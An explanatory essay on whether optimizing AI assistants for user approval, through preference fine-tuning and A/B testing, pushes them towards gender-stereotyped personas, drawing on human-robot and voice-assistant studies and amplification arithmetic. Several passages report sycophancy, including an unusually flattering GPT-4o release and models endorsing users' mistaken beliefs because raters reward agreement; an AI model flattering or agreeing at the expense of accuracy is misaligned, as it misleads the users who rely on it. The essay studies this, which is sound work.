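# Does optimizing AI assistants for user approval select personas that fit social stereotypes?

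## How user approval shapes an assistant's character

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Alexa and Siri present a fairly stable character. Companies shape that character partly by design and partly by learning what users like. They train language models on people's choices between answers and test new versions on samples of users before release. People also apply their beliefs about social groups, especially about men and women, to machines. An assistant optimized for approval might therefore drift towards characters that match those beliefs, such as a deferential helper in one setting and a commanding expert in another.

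*Effects of Gender Stereotypes on Trust and Likability in Spoken Human-Robot Interaction* (Kraus, Kraus et al., 2018) reports a small experiment at Ulm University in Germany, in which people played a taxi dispatcher while a small humanoid robot commented on their decisions. The robot gave everyone the same information, in either an assertive "male" manner or a gentle "female" one. When a participant picked the wrong taxi, the "male" version said flatly that the answer was not correct, gave the reason (roadworks and traffic jams) and told the participant to keep it in mind. The "female" version began with "unfortunately", gave the same reason and ended by telling the participant not to worry. On seven-point scales, those who heard the assertive version trusted the robot more on average (5.57 to 4.95), while those who heard the gentle version liked it more (5.15 to 4.04). In a second task,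 caring for a baby, the difference in trust nearly disappeared (4.90 for assertive, 5.00 for gentle), but people still liked the gentle robot more.

The robot's manner of speaking affected the ratings, but its name and voice, which the researchers varied independently, made no significant difference. Participants perceived the gentle manner as more feminine but did not perceive the assertive manner as significantly more masculine. With 38 people spread over four versions of the robot, the study is too small to settle much, and Kraus and colleagues called for a larger sample. It does show that different kinds of approval can favor different personas. A company that optimized for liking would pick the gentle robot for both jobs, while one that optimized for trust would pick the assertive robot for taxis.

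### Personas, stereotypes and cues

An assistant's persona is the stable character it presents through voice, name, appearance, tone and habits of response. Amazon says in its branding guidelines that Alexa "isn't a person, but she has a persona", and that this persona has no gender identity (quoted in Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues, *Alexa, Google, Siri*, 2021). Users often give it one anyway, as Abercrombie and colleagues found when they counted pronouns in about 39,000 English-language reviews and forum posts. "She" and "her" made up 70 to 77 percent of the pronouns for Alexa, depending on the site, and 81 percent for Siri. For Google Assistant, which has no human name, the share was 37 percent in app reviews and 11 percent in a discussion forum, although it also had a female voice by default.

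A voice alone does not determine a persona's gender. *Gender Ambiguity in Voice Based Assistants* (Mooshammer and Etzrodt, 2022) cites research in which listeners sometimes regarded female-voiced assistants as neutral, or as something else altogether. People also assign gender to assistants without a voice. *AI's assigned gender affects how we interact with it* (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2025) notes that users often do this with ChatGPT, even when its design gives no explicit cue.

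A social stereotype is a widely shared belief about what members of a social group are like or which roles suit them. Stereotypes attach to age, ethnicity and accent as well as to gender, but gender has the longest record in research on machines. Psychologists sort the content of gender stereotypes along two dimensions of social judgement. *Mapping gender stereotypes* defines agency as the pursuit of goals and the handling of tasks, with assertiveness and competence as its two facets. Communion is the maintenance of relationships, and its facets are warmth and morality. The traditional stereotype gives agency to men and communion to women. Moradbakhti, Schreibelmayr and Mara (2022), in *Do Men Have No Need for “Feminist” Artificial Intelligence?*, list typical traits: ambitious, assertive, competent, dominant and independent on the one side, and caring, emotional, friendly, gentle and understanding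 on the other. (Writers on AI also use "agency" for a system's capacity to act without human commands, which is a different matter.)

These beliefs persist to different degrees. Hentschel, Heilman and Peus (2019), in *The Multiple Dimensions of Gender Stereotypes*, had 628 American raters describe men, women or themselves, and found that stereotypes about communion were as common among male raters as among female ones. Eagly, Nater, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Gender stereotypes have changed*, combined 16 representative US opinion polls from 1946 to 2018, with 30,093 respondents. Over that period, the public came to see women as even more communal relative to men, and more people came to believe that the sexes are equally competent. The public still saw men as more agentic, by about the same margin. If the polls are a guide, an assistant today might inherit stereotypes about who takes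 command and who looks after people more than stereotypes about who knows the answer.

Stereotypes affect ratings by changing how well a person seems to fit a role. Most leadership roles call for more agency than communion, the psychologist Alice Eagly told Northwestern University, so women are at a disadvantage because people see them as less ambitious and decisive. With machines, a role-fit effect occurs when people rate an agent higher if its apparent group matches the group they expect in that role. An example would be people rating a male-sounding security robot above an otherwise identical female-sounding one.

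An assistant can seem meek or commanding without seeming male or female, so manner needs its own terms. A deference cue is a sign that the assistant ranks itself below the user, such as flattery, apology or ready agreement. An authority cue is a sign of expertise or command, such as unhedged confidence or complex wording, whether or not the assistant is accurate. Both can affect how people judge an assistant. In *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants*, Mahmood and Huang (2023) found that assistants that apologized for their errors seemed warmer but less competent than those that offered compensation. An assistant can also show both cues at once, such as by endorsing a user's mistaken belief in the tone of a specialist. This is an example of sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Deference isn't always sycophantic,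 since an assistant may be apologizing for a real mistake.

Gender stereotypes associate gentleness with women and assertiveness with men, so a user who likes a gentle assistant may be influenced by a stereotype or may simply like gentleness. To show that a stereotype influences users, a researcher has to show that they reward the same manner differently depending on the agent's apparent group, or on the group that people associate with its job.

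### Social responses to computers

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford University, and several colleagues developed the idea that "computers are social actors." According to this idea, people stereotype computers and apply the same social rules to them as to one another, even though they know computers are machines.

One of their early experiments concerned politeness. A computer tutored participants, tested them and then praised its own performance. Participants then rated the tutor on the same computer, on another computer across the room or on paper. Those who used the same computer gave it significantly higher ratings, much as people soften their opinion of a teacher who asks for it in person. The participants were experienced computer users, and they denied having been polite. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, reviewed a series of such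 experiments and concluded that people apply social rules to computers "mindlessly", without thinking about whether the rules make sense there. Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995), in *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, found in a study of 48 participants that a minimal set of cues was enough to give a computer a recognizable personality, either dominant or submissive.

In 1997, Nass, Youngme Moon and Nancy Green published the experiment that bears most directly on gender. Forty participants took a lesson from a computer with a prerecorded male or female voice. The lesson covered computers and technology, which people associate with men, and love and relationships, which they associate with women. A second computer, also with a male or female voice, then praised the first one's teaching. Voice was the only cue to gender. Participants found praise from a male voice more convincing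 than the same praise from a female voice. They rated the female-voiced tutor as more informative than the male-voiced one about love and relationships, and less informative about technology. Afterwards, all of them said that the voice made no difference and that applying gender stereotypes to a computer would be ludicrous.

The ratings for the two subjects show a pure role-fit effect, because the tutors differed only in voice. The preference for male praise is a more general bias, since it did not depend on whether the voice matched the subject. Forty people is a small sample, the voices date from before anyone owned a voice assistant, and later experiments have not always reproduced the result. But the participants' denials are as important as their ratings, because if people do not notice that a voice influences their judgement, a company that collects their judgements will not learn of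 the influence from them.

More recently, *Beyond the Machine* proposes that users pick up cues about social category from an AI system's voice, face or language, that these cues affect how warm and competent it seems, and that these impressions influence whether users accept it. Companies measure something close to acceptance. User approval, broadly defined, is whatever users or raters signal they like through ratings, choices between answers, thumbs-up clicks or continued use. It influences an assistant's persona in two main ways.

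### From choices between answers to fine-tuning

The first way user approval shapes an assistant's character is through training. A developer starts with a language model that has learned from a very large body of writing to continue text, and trains it further on examples of good answers. Preference-based fine-tuning then makes the model more likely to give answers that people prefer, or that a model of their preferences scores highly.

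In the standard procedure, the language model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. The person may be a user but is often a paid rater. After many thousands of such choices, the developer trains a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer people would prefer. It assigns every answer a single number, its reward. The usual link between rewards and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. In words, the chance that a person picks answer A over answer B depends only on how far A's reward exceeds B's. In symbols, with r(A) and r(B) for the two rewards:

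P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal rewards give a chance of 50 percent. A lead of 1 gives about 73 percent, and a lead of 2 about 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model until the choices that people actually made come out as probable as possible under this formula. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards the answers with high scores. (Some methods skip the separate reward model and fit the language model to the pairs directly, often with the same formula underneath.)

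This procedure does not record why a person chose an answer. Suppose raters compare two corrections of the same mistake, equal in content, and pick the gentler one 55 times out of 100. A reward model that fits those choices exactly will give the gentler answer a reward 0.2 higher. Fine-tuning can turn this slight preference into a strong tendency. Developers usually add a penalty, with weight β, that grows as the language model departs from its starting point. In theory, the best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies the odds of answer A against answer B by exp((r(A) − r(B))/β), where r is the reward. With β at 0.1, a lead of 0.2 multiplies the odds by about 7.4. A model that began by writing gentle and blunt corrections equally often would then write blunt ones only 12 percent of the time, although raters chose them 45 percent of the time.

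That arithmetic describes an idealized case. Real training runs stop short of the theoretical optimum, and developers combine several sources of reward. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of how it updates its models, lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, conformity with the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the answers. The weight given to each signal shapes the result. At least once, OpenAI has added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a separate signal.

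Raters who compare written answers can reward flattery or confidence, but not a voice or a face, so this first route is far more likely to shape an assistant's manner than its apparent gender. Stereotypes could still influence training if raters expect different manners in different jobs, such as a soothing tone from a nursing assistant and a firm one from a legal adviser, because the reward model scores each answer together with its prompt.

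### From candidate version to release

The second way user approval shapes an assistant's character is through product testing, when the company chooses among finished versions. In 2025, according to OpenAI, its teams tried many small changes to the training process separately, then combined the promising ones into a single candidate. Automated tests measured the candidate's abilities, personality and safety, and experienced staff used it and judged how it behaved. If it still looked like an improvement, the company ran an A/B test, which gave different versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compared their reactions. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, users' preferences between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use. Managers then decided whether to launch. In April 2025, good results on these measures contributed to the release of an unusually flattering version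 of GPT-4o.

With random assignment, a company can tell that the new version caused the difference in users' reactions, but not which feature was responsible, because each new version combines many changes. A version might win because it is more accurate, because it apologizes more, or both. The totals also pool all kinds of tasks and users, so an effect like the one in Ulm, where the assertive manner won trust for taxis but not for baby care, could cancel out or disappear in the average unless someone looks for it.

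Product tests can shape parts of a persona that written comparisons cannot, such as its voice, name or avatar. A company can offer users two versions and keep the one they return to. Updates give companies frequent chances to make such choices. OpenAI, for example, released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. The clicks a company uses to choose between versions can also serve as training data for the next one.

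### Three claims to keep apart

The worry that approval selects stereotyped personas rests on three claims, and each could be true even if the next is false. One is that users reward stereotyped agents, which experiments on people, like those at Stanford and Ulm, can test. These experiments have to distinguish liking an agent's manner from holding a belief about a social group. They also have to use measures similar to the data companies collect, since trust ratings on a questionnaire may not rise and fall with thumbs-up clicks.

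The claim that optimization passes these rewards on is about engineering, and it could be false even if every user stereotyped every machine. Raters may see only text, rewards for accuracy may outweigh rewards for tone, or a company may choose its assistant's voice without consulting users. The claim could also be true for deference and authority but false for gender. Approval would then still shape the assistant's character, but not through a stereotype.

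The remaining claim is that users would not endorse the result on reflection, meaning once they know what influenced their choice and have had time to consider it. The Stanford participants who called it ludicrous to stereotype a computer might well have disowned their ratings if someone had shown them the pattern. But a person who finds a gentle correction easier to take can read the whole Ulm study and still prefer the gentle robot.

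## The case that approval selects stereotyped personas

In 2019 UNESCO published *I'd Blush If I Could*, a report by Mark West, Rebecca Kraut and Han Ei Chew. The title was the reply that Siri, in its default female voice, gave to a user who called it a slut. UNESCO objected that most leading voice assistants had female voices and an obliging manner. Amazon and Apple had defended the female voices by citing academic research in which people preferred them, according to a passage quoted in Silicon UK's *Digital Assistants Enforce Gender Bias*. UNESCO answered that this defence dismisses the question of bias and amounts to saying that companies profit by pleasing customers, that customers want an assistant that sounds like a woman, and that a female voice therefore makes the most money.

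UNESCO was writing about voices and stock replies, but the same reasoning applies to any trait that users reward. With the addition of recent work on how language models learn from ratings, it becomes an argument with four premises:

1. The people who rate assistants hold stereotypes about social groups and apply them to machines.
2. These stereotypes influence their ratings, perhaps only slightly, but in a consistent direction.
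3. Optimization enlarges any consistent leaning in the ratings.
4. Nothing in the ratings marks a leaning as prejudice, so training treats it like any other preference.

If all four are true, an assistant optimized for approval will drift towards stereotyped personas unless someone steps in. This can happen even if nobody at the company wants it and most raters have no strong preference.

### Why ratings might carry stereotypes

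People describe voice assistants according to the old division between agency and communion. The researcher Ashley Martin told Stanford Graduate School of Business that people said male assistants "got things done" and called female ones "helpful". People even referred to a device as "he" or "she" when its invented name, Miuu, was meant to sound neutral.

There is some evidence that prejudice affects how people evaluate assistants as well as how they describe them. Pinelli, Sarda and Bry found in *How Can I Help You?* (2023) that people's judgements of male and female conversational agents in customer service varied with their own hostile sexism (antagonism towards women). If raters differ in this way, a preference for stereotyped personas does not have to be common to affect the overall result. If one rater in ten always picks the stereotyped persona and the other nine choose at random,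 that persona wins 55 percent of comparisons.

Other researchers make a similar argument about deference cues without discussing gender. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that when preference labels "reward affirmation", models learn to confuse emotional support with agreement. Raters judge a single exchange, so they favor what feels pleasant at the time over what helps later. Their evidence includes Cheng and colleagues' finding that models endorse questionable framings far more often than people do. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, suggest that raters may also favor agreement because they share the mistaken belief in the prompt. They conjecture that this bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, as happens when a user gives a thumbs-up.

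UNESCO's evidence is weaker support than it may seem for the claim that users' preferences shape personas. The companies pointed to those preferences, but UNESCO put much of the blame on a shortage of women in technical teams. Women made up 12 percent of AI researchers and 6 percent of software developers, according to UN News' *Are robots sexist?*. Designers who share a stereotype can build a submissive female assistant without consulting users, and they can also change the design. Abercrombie and colleagues report that Siri had a female voice by default in 17 of 21 languages until 2021, when Apple announced that users would choose a voice during set-up, as UNESCO had recommended.

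UNESCO also feared that the assistants would strengthen the stereotype. MIT Technology Review's *Female voice assistants fuel damaging gender stereotypes says UN study* summarizes its argument that a female voice always on hand to take orders signals that women are docile and eager to please. If so, the bias reinforces itself, because the people who rate the next assistants will be used to the current ones.

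### How optimization enlarges a small leaning

Suppose that raters compare two personas whose answers are otherwise equally good, and pick the stereotyped one in 55 percent of pairs. As with the gentle and blunt corrections earlier, the gap between the two rewards is then ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.20. In that example, β was the weight of the penalty for departing from the starting model. Below, β means the inverse, the strength of optimization, so a penalty weight of 0.1 becomes a β of 10. This is how Shapira and colleagues use the letter. In their notation, the ideal result of fine-tuning is

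new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(β × reward)

where the sign ∝ means "proportional to". With only two personas, fine-tuning multiplies the odds of the stereotyped one by exp(β × 0.20). The effect depends heavily on β and on how often the model used that persona to begin with:

| β | Odds multiplied by | Share after a 50% start | Share after a 1% start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.7 | 73% | 3% |
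| 10 | 7.4 | 88% | 7% |
| 20 | 55 | 98% | 36% |

These strengths are not extreme. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives the same result for two options and puts the usual penalty weight between 0.01 and 0.1, which means a β of 10 to 100. At a β of 100, a fully optimized model that started out using both personas equally would use the less popular one about once in 500 million answers.

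Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that without the penalty, a 51 to 49 split in preferences is enough to make the model give the majority's answer every time. They call the near-disappearance of minority preferences "preference collapse" and argue that it can happen even with a penalty and a reward model that represents people's preferences perfectly, so a more accurate reward model would not solve the problem.

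Voting has a similar effect when a company chooses between two finished versions. If 100 independent raters each have a 55 percent chance of picking the stereotyped version, it wins a majority about 82 percent of the time. With 1,000 raters, it wins about 99.9 percent of the time, because its expected lead grows from 10 votes to 100 while the typical chance variation in that lead grows only from about 10 to about 31. Collecting more ratings makes the result less random but does not reduce a bias that the raters share.

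All these figures assume that the two personas differ in nothing else raters care about. A persona that gains 0.2 for its manner but loses 0.3 for its mistakes will become rarer. The figures for voting also assume that raters judge independently, and those for fine-tuning assume that training reaches its theoretical optimum.

The effect of optimization also depends on how the model behaved before fine-tuning, as the last column of the table shows. Shapira and colleagues prove that the change in a behaviour depends on how variable it was beforehand, so a model that almost never condescends has little condescension to amplify. They developed their theorem with sycophancy in mind, but it covers any behaviour that a researcher can score. It also shows that optimization makes a behaviour rarer if the reward model scores it lower. When they tested public reward models on questions that included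 a user's mistaken belief, agreement scored higher than correction on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, while correction scored higher on most prompts.

A persona that wins most comparisons does not always have a higher average reward either. Suppose raters prefer the stereotyped persona 60 percent of the time in nine situations out of ten, but in the tenth they find it offensive and pick it only 2 percent of the time. It wins 54 percent of all comparisons, yet its average reward is slightly lower (by 0.02) because the formula weights lopsided defeats heavily. Under light optimization, the persona would become a little rarer overall. Optimization may therefore select against blatant stereotypes, and the argument is more plausible for mild ones that nobody minds much.

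The remaining premise, that nothing in the ratings marks a leaning as prejudice, is the easiest to defend. When a program checks whether code runs or a proof is valid, a reward that favors wrong answers is plainly a fault. A reward model has no such standard because it is meant to reproduce what people prefer. Developers also can't easily tell where a leaning came from, and it may not have come from raters. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) traced differences in how reward models score words related to agency and communion to the language models they were built on.

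Amplifying the majority's choice is often useful because it removes random errors, much as a vote does. In one widely used set of comparisons, raters disagree with one another 37 percent of the time, and Slocum and colleagues note that much of this is probably random error. But amplifying the majority's choice also removes the preferences of people who would rather have a less stereotyped assistant. A developer who wants to treat these preferences differently from errors needs a reason from outside the data. Developers can subtract a penalty for an unwanted trait once they can reliably detect it, but someone first has to decide that the trait is unwanted.

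### A fixed persona or one that changes with the topic

So far the stereotyped persona has had the same advantage on every request. With a role-fit effect, the persona that people prefer depends on the job. Suppose that half of all requests are about caring for someone and half are technical, and that raters give a gentle manner 0.2 more reward than a firm one on the caring requests and 0.2 less on the technical ones.

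These gaps cancel for an assistant with one fixed manner. Gentle and firm personas earn the same average reward, so optimization favors neither. If 70 percent of requests were about caring, the average gap would be 0.08 in favor of gentleness, and at a β of 10 the gentle persona's share would rise from 50 to 69 percent. The persona that suits the most common kind of request would then be favored for all the others too.

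A language model can adjust its manner to each prompt. In the evenly divided case, a model that is gentle about caring and firm about technology scores 0.1 higher per answer than any fixed persona. At a β of 10, it would be gentle in 88 percent of its answers about caring and 12 percent of its technical ones. Across all requests it would still be gentle half the time, as it was before training, so an auditor would have to sort the answers by topic to see the change.

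Shapira and colleagues describe the same pattern in sycophancy. Raters who reward agreement favour a model that agrees with whoever is asking, whichever side of a debate that person is on, so the model can learn to agree even from data that represent both sides equally. Similarly, a balanced set of caring and technical tasks would not stop a model from learning to match its manner to the role.

The example assumes equal and opposite gaps for simplicity. *Gender and task alignment influences the credibility of feminine but not masculine* (Videira and DeAndrea, 2026) found no general preference for female assistants over male ones. Assistants that people perceived as very feminine had the highest credibility on stereotypically feminine tasks and the lowest on stereotypically masculine tasks. The credibility of masculine assistants did not depend on the task. This supports the idea that a preference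 can reverse between tasks without showing up in the average, but it suggests that the gaps come mainly from changes in how people judge feminine assistants. Credibility is also only one part of approval.

### When the text shows no gender

The weakest step in the argument is linking stereotypes about groups to a style of writing, because plain text has no voice or face. A gender stereotype could influence ratings of plain text only if raters associated its style with women or men and rated it higher because of that association.

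There is now good evidence that people can make the association. In *A Cracked Mirror* (Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, 2026), 1,060 American adults each held five three-minute text chats with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Mistral Medium 3.5, knowing that they were talking to AI. Before each chat, the researchers instructed the model to come across at one of seven levels from "very masculine" to "very feminine", without telling it how. Participants then rated their partner on the same scale. Their average ratings moved with the instructions, but less than the labels implied. When the instruction was "neither masculine nor feminine", the average was 2.73 on a scale from 0 (very masculine) to 6 (very feminine), slightly on the masculine side of the midpoint.

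The topic affected these impressions too. Under masculine instructions, models seemed most masculine when chatting about sports and least masculine when chatting about relationships. Wong and Kim (2023), in *ChatGPT Is More Likely to Be Perceived as Male Than Female*, had earlier found that the task had a similar effect. ChatGPT was judged male by 75 percent of the people who watched it do ordinary work, such as summarizing or coding, and had to choose between male and female. A video of it giving emotional support shifted the average impression to the female side.

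However, both teams asked people to judge gender, which may have prompted a thought that an ordinary rater would never have. When Wong and Kim added "neutral" to the choices, 93 percent of participants chose it. But when they asked people to give ChatGPT a human name, about four out of five of the names that participants classed as male or female were male. The association between ChatGPT and men seems to exist, but most people don't seem to have it actively in mind.

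It is much less clear that people reward a manner because of the gender they associate with it. Fadaei and colleagues measured perception rather than approval. In their comments, some participants found the feminine style (long replies, "aww", "sweetie") warm and cheerful, while others found it annoying or infantilizing. The short, direct masculine style seemed logical to some and rude to others. These styles also differ from deference and authority cues, since a model can call someone "darling" while contradicting them, or give a terse answer that is full of doubt.

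In the study closest to a direct test, Mahmood and Huang had 40 people shop with a mock smart speaker that made mistakes and then either apologized or offered compensation. Men reacted more sociably to an apologetic assistant with a feminine voice than to an equally apologetic one with a masculine voice. This fits the argument that people reward the same deference more when it comes from a group they expect to be deferential. But the sample was small, the effect appeared among men, and the voice made the assistant's gender obvious.

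Raters could also stereotype a text-only assistant based on its job. They might want an AI nursing assistant to be soothing because they picture nurses as women, but frightened patients may need a soothing tone from anyone. A researcher could separate the two explanations by comparing jobs that make similar emotional demands but are associated with different sexes. If raters wanted more gentleness in the job they associate with women, a stereotype would be the more likely cause.

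Anderson and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for deference in text. They think rewards for smooth interactions push an assistant into a single persona, the "compliant concierge", whatever role the user needs. If so, a model would defer to someone debugging code about as readily as to someone caring for a parent, whereas a role-fit effect would make it defer more to the caregiver.

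## The case that the worry is overstated or the preference legitimate

Some critics of this argument doubt that optimizing for approval pushes assistants towards stereotypes strongly enough to matter. Others accept that it might, but see nothing wrong with giving users a character they like. The first objection weakens the second, because if a voice or manner that fits a stereotype barely affects how people rate an assistant, users lose little when a company declines to provide it.

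### Small and unstable effects

The doubters' best evidence comes from robotics. In *Robot's Gendering Trouble*, Perugia and Lisy (2023) reviewed 35 papers, with 3,902 participants, in which researchers had given the same humanoid robot at least two genders. They concluded that a robot's gender does not affect how much people like or accept it, and that its strongest effect is on stereotyping. In one such experiment, described by Pinelli and colleagues, people thought a short-haired "male" robot was more agentic than a long-haired one and better suited to repair work. If Perugia and Lisy are right, the argument's second premise fails, because people can stereotype a machine without rating it any higher.

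Their conclusion does not rule out small effects, however. The papers averaged about 110 participants each, and a researcher would need about 780 independent choices to reliably tell a 55 percent preference from an even split. Individual null results, such as one Bryant and colleagues obtained with 150 people, have the same weakness. Role-fit effects that reverse between jobs can also cancel out in an overall average.

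At an optimization strength (β) of 10, a 50.5 percent preference for the stereotyped persona would raise its share from 50 to only about 55 percent, a change most people would never notice. But detecting a preference that slight would take nearly 80,000 choices, and anyone who thinks the worry is overstated would need a similar number to rule out a larger one. The choices would also have to resemble the ones companies collect, and researchers would have to analyze them task by task.

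The inconsistency of users' preferences may be a better defence than their small size, because opposing preferences can cancel out. Sollfrank and Kim (2023), in *The Effect of Gender Stereotypes in Voice Commerce*, found that shoppers viewed a female-voiced assistant more favourably when it recommended a product they associated with women, and some reconsidered their choice. But men seemed to prefer a female voice in general, while women preferred a voice that matched the product. For a product associated with men, men would then favour a female voice and women a male one.

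People do not always prefer a match. *When Is Congruence Optimal?* describes a virtual reality experiment with sales avatars in which participants preferred a matching avatar when the impression was cuteness or healthiness, but a mismatched one when it was interestingness. The experiment did not concern gender. Such inconsistent preferences suggest the worry is overstated only if they cancel out within one kind of request, since a language model can adjust its manner to each kind.

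### Weak cues, pretraining and competition

Pinelli and colleagues tested what people expect when signs of gender are weak, as they usually are in text. They described customer-service situations, such as seeking banking advice or shopping for a beauty device, to 271 French-speaking participants and asked what gender would suit a conversational agent with no gender cues. On a scale from 1 (male) to 5 (female), the average answer was 2.84 for stereotypically male situations and 3.23 for stereotypically female ones.

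This result partly supports both sides, because people applied the stereotype to an agent without a voice or face, but their answers stayed close to the midpoint. They wanted slightly more competence in the male situations than in the female ones (4.62 versus 4.46 out of 5), but did not want reliably more warmth in the female ones. Pinelli and colleagues also asked them to answer for an average customer, so the figures may reflect what people think others want. To show that text cues are too weak to matter, researchers would have to compare jobs associated with different sexes, as suggested earlier, and find no difference in the manner that raters reward.

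Christian and colleagues' work on reward models suggests that stereotyped behaviour might also come from pretraining, before anyone rates a model's answers. But fine-tuning could still amplify that bias. To rule out user approval as a cause, researchers would have to compare the same model before and after preference-based fine-tuning and find no more stereotyping afterwards.

Some doubters expect competition to limit the problem. People who use an assistant for work want correct answers, so a company whose assistant favors flattery or bluster over accuracy will lose them to a rival. This requires users to notice the distortion and care enough to switch. They may not discover for a year that a confident answer about tax law was wrong, and a pleasant answer may never give them a reason to look elsewhere.

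Competition does not seem to force every company to give its chatbot a gender. Adewumi, Liwicki and Liwicki (2022), in *State-of-the-art in Open-domain Conversational AI*, classified 100 chatbots and found 37 female, 20 male, 40 genderless and 3 that offered both options. Among 20 that ran on Facebook Messenger, 13 were genderless. But none of eight popular commercial assistants, including Alexa and Siri, was genderless. Five were female, two were male and one offered both options.

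Competition may also increase variety for reasons that have little to do with fairness. In *Gender Stereotyping's Influence on the Perceived Competence of Siri and Co* (2020), Ernst and Herm-Stapelberg had German students put eight requests to a supposed smart speaker, which gave everyone the same answers in either a male or a female voice. Students rated the male voice as more competent (5.33 to 4.85 out of 7). Ernst and Herm-Stapelberg suggested that companies might benefit from "at least also" offering male voices, since people may abandon an assistant they consider incompetent. The evidence is thin because only 23 students took part, and a gap that large in the predicted direction would arise about 9 percent of the time if voice made no difference. But if the result is real, companies that followed this suggestion would give users more choice by catering to the belief that men are more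 competent.

### The case for a familiar assistant

Designers can have a reason to use stereotypes even if they don't believe them. Fossa and Sucameli (2022), in *Gender Bias and Conversational Agents*, describe a strategy they call "bias alignment", in which a designer gives an agent cues that trigger the same social biases as a person doing the job would. People routinely infer traits such as competence or kindness from visible characteristics such as age, dress or sex. A machine that fits these habits becomes familiar "without requiring extra cognitive efforts on the user part", while one that ignores them may confuse people or put them off. Robot developers similarly expect human-like cues to make interaction more natural and intuitive, according to Grassini et al. (2026), who warn that the cues may also bring in stereotypes.

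To examine this reasoning, Fossa and Sucameli imagine a company developing an assistant for basic car maintenance. Its customers think of mechanics as men and of men as more authoritative. A low-pitched voice would fit their idea of a mechanic and make the assistant seem more credible, at almost no cost to the company.

Marketing researchers have tested the same idea on shoppers. *The effect of gender stereotypes on artificial intelligence recommendations* (Ahn, Kim and Sung, 2022) found that people judged a male AI agent more competent and a female one warmer. They responded better to the male agent when it recommended a product people buy for its usefulness, and to the female agent when it recommended one people buy for pleasure. *The influence of consumers´ perceived fit between gender of the virtual character* (Hoppen, 2013) found that, among 183 participants, those who saw a better fit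 between a shopping website's virtual character and the product were more satisfied with the character, trusted the retailer more and were more likely to buy. For gender-neutral products, the character's gender made no significant difference to the fit.

Some researchers turn such findings into advice for companies. *The Effect of AI Agent Gender on Trust and Grounding* (2024) recommends considering how an agent's gender fits the brand, because buyers of functional products look for competence and buyers of experiential products respond to warmth. In its experiment with 187 people in virtual car showrooms, participants trusted a male agent more than a female one for a practical car (4.16 versus 3.66 on a seven-point scale). *Untouchable them* (2024) offers a strategy for dealing with angry customers, based on a lab study and a field study with 826 participants in total. Female chatbots were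 more likely than male ones to increase these customers' satisfaction.

These studies give companies a reason to match, but not all of them are solid. Hoppen did not randomly assign how well people thought the character fitted, so some participants may have rated everything generously. The car study is inconsistent about which agent had more "grounding", or mutual understanding, for the experiential brand. It is the female agent in the abstract but the male agent in the results section (4.34 to 3.81).

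Most of the studies also measure how readily people accept a recommendation, not how well it serves them. A voice that makes someone more likely to buy a car helps the seller, but it helps the buyer only if the car is a good choice. The case for the preference is stronger when the advice is sound and people would otherwise ignore it. A patient who takes the right medicine because a reminder comes in a familiar, soothing voice benefits, even if the voice is soothing because it fits a stereotype.

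### Whose taste should decide

The argument from user autonomy doesn't depend on these benefits. Adults choose their own doctors, novels and radio presenters without having to justify their taste, and an assistant is something they may talk to every day, often in private. Developers also have no neutral character to fall back on, because every voice has some pitch and every correction has some tone. Adewumi and colleagues note that some people find an ungendered, robotic voice eerie. A developer who overrides users' preferences will therefore probably substitute their own. UNESCO's own complaint that the teams who build assistants include few women is a reason to distrust developers' taste as well as users'.

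Respect for users' autonomy is a good argument for letting each person choose, but a weaker one for optimizing a single assistant for everyone's approval. Anyone who values autonomy should object when fine-tuning nearly eliminates the manner that a large minority prefers. Letting users pick a voice during set-up, as Apple does with Siri, respects their autonomy better than a default based on what most people prefer.

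A developer can also override user ratings for reasons other than taste. Few people would call it paternalistic to train a model not to give a popular wrong answer. The dispute is about traits that make a model neither less accurate nor more dangerous.

It also matters whether users are aware of their preferences. Fossa and Sucameli worry that technology could strengthen biases that users hold unintentionally, "working against their own moral aspirations". A man makes a choice when he asks for a female voice, but not when a company infers from his clicks that he trusts men more about money and gives him a male-sounding financial adviser without telling him. But someone defending the preference can reply that people seldom know why they like anything, and that a preference is still theirs even if they cannot explain it.

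### When a preference costs other people something

A preference can be sincere and widely shared and still be a poor reason for a company to act. American courts faced this problem when airlines refused to hire men as cabin crew. Celio Diaz applied to Pan American World Airways in 1967, and the company rejected him because it hired only women for the job. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbade sex discrimination in hiring unless a person's sex was "reasonably necessary to the normal operation" of the business. The trial court sided with Pan Am, finding that passengers overwhelmingly preferred stewardesses, that women were better at reassuring anxious travellers and giving courteous service, and that an applicant's sex was the best available way to screen for these qualities.

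In *Diaz v. Pan American World Airways* (1971), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed that decision without disputing these findings. It held that the word "necessary" calls for a test of business necessity, not convenience. An airline's primary function is to carry people safely, and nobody had suggested that male stewards interfered with that. Pan Am employed 283 of them on foreign flights. The court said that passengers' preferences were largely "these very prejudices the Act was meant to overcome". Customer preference could count only if the company would otherwise be unable to perform its primary function. The same court later held in *Levin v. Delta Air Lines Inc* that the essence of an airline's business includes safety but not satisfying a supposed taste for attractive attendants.

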